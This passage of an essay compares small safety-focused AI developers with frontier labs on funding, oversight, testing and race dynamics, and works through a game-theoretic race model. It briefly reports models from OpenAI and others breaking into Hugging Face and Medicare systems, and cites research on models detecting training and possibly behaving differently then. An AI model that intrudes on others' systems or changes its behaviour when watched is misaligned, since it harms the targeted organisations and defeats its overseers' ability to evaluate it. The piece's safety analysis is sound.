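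Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a large-scale harm would need the Predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, and random errors are rarely coordinated. They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. They argue for both claims without measuring *R* or *C*. Training could still favour dangerous models by accident if something useful for prediction also makes a model dangerous. The paper allows for such accidents, but its proof assumes that their effect is limited.

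A related worry is that the Predictor might contain information that its answers don't include. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't fully solve this problem. Part of the defence is that the Explainer must write its reasoning in sentences that people can inspect, but some of what a model represents internally may not be expressible in sentences.

The result also doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, the safety of agents built around it, or mistakes caused by missing data. For example, if the training material contains almost nothing about a new kind of pathogen, a perfectly honest guardrail may still fail to recognise a recipe for it.

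LawZero can't yet test the whole design, because the paper specifies what the software for separating facts from claims must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The experiments on LawZero's research page use open models from other organisations. In one, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while they processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish between two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. This is useful safety research because a model that can tell when it is in training might behave differently then, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

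In January Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution. He is one of the world's leading AI researchers, but the idea being tested is his own. So far, LawZero has a detailed design and a conditional proof.

It may sell a narrower tool first. Its managers told Patriquin that they aimed first to build a guardrail for other companies' models, possibly through partners such as Cohere, and might later build a complete rival to ChatGPT or Claude. A guardrail doesn't have to match a frontier model at everything, so a small developer could realistically build one. If it works, though, it could also let large developers release agents they would otherwise have held back.

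### The comparison with OpenAI

Conjecture is a for-profit company that Connor Leahy and others founded in London in 2022. That year it published a policy restricting who may learn about research that could speed up dangerous capabilities. It set out its plan for bounded, understandable AI in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), but the plan does not seem to have led to a frontier model.

In the table, a dash means that the answer is not established.

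| | SSI | LawZero | Conjecture | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $7 billion or $8 billion raised | Over $35 million by August 2025; later, up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | – | $122 billion raised in March 2026, about $15 billion in November |
| Staff | Over 50 (August 2026) | About 40 (July 2026) | – | About 4,500 (July 2026) |
| Published safety research | None known | Theory, plus experiments on other organisations' models | Proposals and technical posts | 28 papers from January 2023 to May 2026 |
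| Own models released | None known | None known | – | GPT-6 Astra and many others |
| External testing | Not disclosed | No released model to test | – | METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and others |
| Safety framework | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Policy on sharing risky research | Preparedness Framework |
| Whistleblowing policy | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | – | Published in full |
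| Known break-ins by its models | None | None | None | Hugging Face, Medicare |
| Legal form | Company; any outside oversight not disclosed | Non-profit with its own board | Company | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit's control |

LawZero's non-profit status is the clearest advantage in the table, because it means there are no shareholders who could demand a profitable launch. The organization appointed its first board in January 2026, with Nike Foundation founder Maria Eitel as chair and Bengio as one of six members. LawZero (2026) gave the board the job of protecting the mission and listed fundraising and planning for computing power among its priorities for the year. The announcement doesn't explain who could stop a training run if Bengio wanted to continue.

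OpenAI has done more of nearly everything that outsiders can check, but it is also the only one of the four developers whose models have broken into other organisations' systems. A critic could reasonably prefer LawZero, which has 40 people and a proof, to OpenAI, which has 4,500 people and a policy. But the two records come from very different situations, because OpenAI has trained some of the world's most capable models and LawZero hasn't.

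### A clean record with nothing on sale

If a developer has never released a model, customers have had no chance to misuse one, so a careless developer would have the same clean record as a careful one. That record therefore shouldn't change an initial 50% estimate that the developer takes safety seriously.

The same problem affects evidence of restraint. Neither SSI nor LawZero has had to decide publicly whether to release a finished product after an alarming test result. Anthropic's decision about Mythos and OpenAI's about GPT-6.1 Astra were imperfect evidence, but people could examine them.

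SSI has made one visible sacrifice by refusing a sale that would have made its owners a great deal of money. CNBC reported in June 2025 that Meta had tried to buy the company, and Sutskever said publicly that SSI wanted to see its work through. But a founder who cared only about wealth might also have refused, if he expected the company to be worth much more later.

A developer with nothing on sale can cause harm. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. SSI will be able to train much larger models once it has ten times the computing power, but outsiders don't know what tests it would run first or how it would isolate those models.

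### The case for small developers

People who trust small safety-focused developers more than large ones usually rely on something like this argument:

1. Staff who join for the mission will resist dangerous shortcuts, even at some cost to themselves.
2. A small developer feels less commercial pressure because it has few or no customers.
3. Without product deadlines, it can take as long as safety requires.
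4. It will therefore take fewer risks than a large developer would with an equally capable model.

Hiring people who believe in the mission probably helps at first. But OpenAI did this too, and when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Many of them may have thought his return was best for the mission, but they also had shares that would have lost value if the company collapsed. SSI lost one of its three founders, Gross, to Meta in 2025. A small team of believers can also be too agreeable. If all 50 people accept the founder's theory of why their model is safe, nobody may look for mistakes in it.

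The claim about commercial pressure doesn't fit SSI well. Globes reports that investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. An investor who bought shares at a valuation of $32 billion and hopes for a tenfold return needs SSI to be worth $320 billion. SSI's lack of customers has delayed this pressure but not removed it, and the pressure could be strongest when SSI has a model worth selling.

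LawZero is in a better position. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that if other developers' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles". This is easy to say in advance, but LawZero has no shareholders who would object to that outcome.

LawZero's main source of money could bring a different kind of pressure. LawZero has said it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The two governments have now offered several times what donors had given by August 2025. Canadian ministers welcomed the deal as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms" and support jobs. The governments may never interfere with the research, but LawZero would find it awkward to tell them that the safest course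 was to build nothing.

Developers without products still face deadlines. Baker publicly set one for SSI, whether or not Sutskever had agreed to it. LawZero's first $30 million was due to run out around the end of 2026, so it had to convince new funders by then. A grant deadline is gentler than a launch deadline because funders may accept a paper where customers want a working model, but it still gives developers a reason to report good news.

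Small developers also have to pay for computing power. Wikipedia's *LawZero* cites a statement by the organisation, first quoted in the Globe and Mail, that the "vast majority" of its spending goes on compute. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, C$300 million would last less than a week and SSI's $7 billion less than five months. LawZero needs much less than Anthropic if it builds only a guardrail, but building a rival to Claude would take far more money, which would have to come from customers, investors or a much more generous government.

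On the same July day that Nvidia announced its investment in SSI, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to it. A chipmaker can back both safety research and a race to superintelligence, since both use its products. A small developer that relies on one supplier may find it hard to criticise that supplier's other customers, or to argue that the world should train fewer large models.

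Security is another weak point. Keeping phones out of the office makes it harder for an employee to leak a secret, but it doesn't stop a hacker who enters through the network. Good protection against a hostile government needs specialists around the clock, and SSI's 50 employees can't provide many of those while also doing the research. Testing is hard to staff for the same reason. A dangerous-capability team of ten would be a fifth of SSI's staff but a tiny part of OpenAI's. SSI does have the money to hire outside testers.

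The lack of scrutiny worries me most, to the extent that it applies.

LawZero publishes its assumptions, so critics can challenge them before anyone builds the system. SSI does not, so its mistakes can go unnoticed for years. It has no customers to report strange behaviour and no grade to lose, and some of the legal duties described earlier may not apply to it because it has no revenue. If it went straight to superintelligence, outsiders would first test its methods on the most dangerous model it had ever made.

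The argument works reasonably well for a non-profit that does theory and small experiments. It is much weaker for a secretive company with billions of dollars and a plan to build superintelligence, even though both have very few employees.

### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's founders reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that someone would build very powerful AI anyway, and that it would be better for careful developers to be among the leaders. A leading developer can study the most capable models, pay for good security and testing, and influence competitors and governments. This takes a lot of money, which the developer can get by selling models.

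Some evidence supports the claim about influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and Altman quickly said he would match Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei has since written a second essay on slowing the industry down, which lists five things he thinks AI legislation should include. Politicians have reason to listen when a company worth about $2 trillion asks them to regulate it.

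But building a frontier model is an expensive way to gain influence, and some people have gained it without one. METR proposed safety frameworks before Anthropic wrote one. Bengio leads an international report on AI safety and persuaded two governments to fund LawZero before it had released a model.

Critics dispute the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway. Each new leading developer, however careful, hires researchers, buys chips and gives the others another rival to beat. It also shows investors that there is room for another. If several companies join the race because they think it is inevitable, they help make it inevitable. Defenders can answer that in 2021 OpenAI and Google were already well ahead and one start-up wouldn't have changed much, but that answer is much weaker now that Anthropic is no longer small.

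### How a race reduces caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the first to finish wins everything. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

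A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that adds a little safety gains that amount whenever it wins, so its gain per unit of safety is 1/*n*. But each unit also lowers its chance of winning by 1/*μ*, and losing the race costs it *e* × *s*. The teams stop adding safety when the gain equals the loss:

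1/*n* = *es*/*μ*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the results for *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3125 | about 69% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 37.5% |

Adding a fifth team raises the danger even if its staff are as careful as the others'. Halving the enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. A higher *μ* also lowers the danger, because the outcome of the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

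If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team can maintain a safety level no higher than its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. Above that level, the second team would rather drop its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.25. This gives some support to people who want a careful developer to be well ahead. It also helps explain why Anthropic's current policy makes a pause depend on how far ahead the company is.

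In the model, teams are most careful when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. This complicates the case for developers being more open, although publishing how well a safeguard works is different from publishing how close a rival is to winning.

The model leaves out a lot. Real developers sell many products instead of running one race, and they learn from smaller accidents along the way. They can copy each other's safety research, governments can punish them, and some precautions improve a product as well as delaying it. The model also assumes that all teams have the same enmity, meaning that they mind equally if another team wins. If a single developer stopped minding who won, it would choose more safety but win less often, so its caution would matter only in the races it still won.

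LawZero doesn't count as an extra competing team as long as it sells guardrails to other developers or gives its methods away. SSI fits that description fairly well. With a tenfold increase in computing power and a first model apparently on the way, it gives OpenAI and Anthropic another competitor to worry about, whatever its founders intend.

### What money changed at OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as the kind of organisation people now hope LawZero will be. It was a non-profit with a small staff and no product, and its founders said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said they had donated only about $130 million.

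OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another careful project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. In the race model, this would mean setting *e* close to zero towards such a rival. OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the promise.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, which donations wouldn't provide. They created a for-profit arm that limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The limit was very generous, but it did cap how much investors could gain if OpenAI succeeded. The 2025 restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares.

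According to JNS, OpenAI concentrated more on products and revenue after ChatGPT, which reportedly left Sutskever's team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. This fits Leike's complaint about computing power. OpenAI had started with staff chosen for the mission, no shareholders and no deadlines, but it gave up two of the three to pay for larger models.

Money may not have caused every change at OpenAI, which also had a new leader, far more capable models and, eventually, strong competitors. OpenAI also wasn't obviously more careful when it was small. It withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019 but had no dangerous-capability evaluations, safety framework or outside evaluators like those it has now. Much of that improvement came because the models had become more dangerous, and some of it came only after things had gone wrong.

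### What money changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 with a $124 million funding round led by Jaan Tallinn, who is now also a LawZero donor. Anthropic tried to avoid some of OpenAI's problems by writing its mission into its legal form and later creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

As the developer grew, it could afford work that would have been too much for a small one, such as its very large search for further break-ins. A weaker model than Mythos might also have missed many of the flaws that Mythos found and software makers then had time to fix. Both examples support the view that safety needs large funds.

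The drawbacks are just as easy to find. Anthropic went from holding back the first Claude to releasing some of the most capable models in the world, and it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its stock-market listing in November coincided with a burst of releases. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had released two new models. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem by then, but critics of the race would have predicted this timing.

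With the money from its listing, Anthropic has more than $200 billion, enough to survive a long pause, and is in a better financial position than ever to be cautious. But its spending commitments for the next twelve months are slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Public shareholders will also watch its sales every quarter, so raising this money has made a long pause harder to justify to the people who provided it.

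Two companies are a small sample, especially when one grew out of the other and both compete in the same market. Still, they suggest that an organisation's early purpose and size are poor guides to what it will do once it needs billions of dollars. SSI has already reached that point. It has raised about as much as Anthropic had by late 2023, with a sixth of the staff, but unlike Anthropic at that time, it has not published a safety framework.
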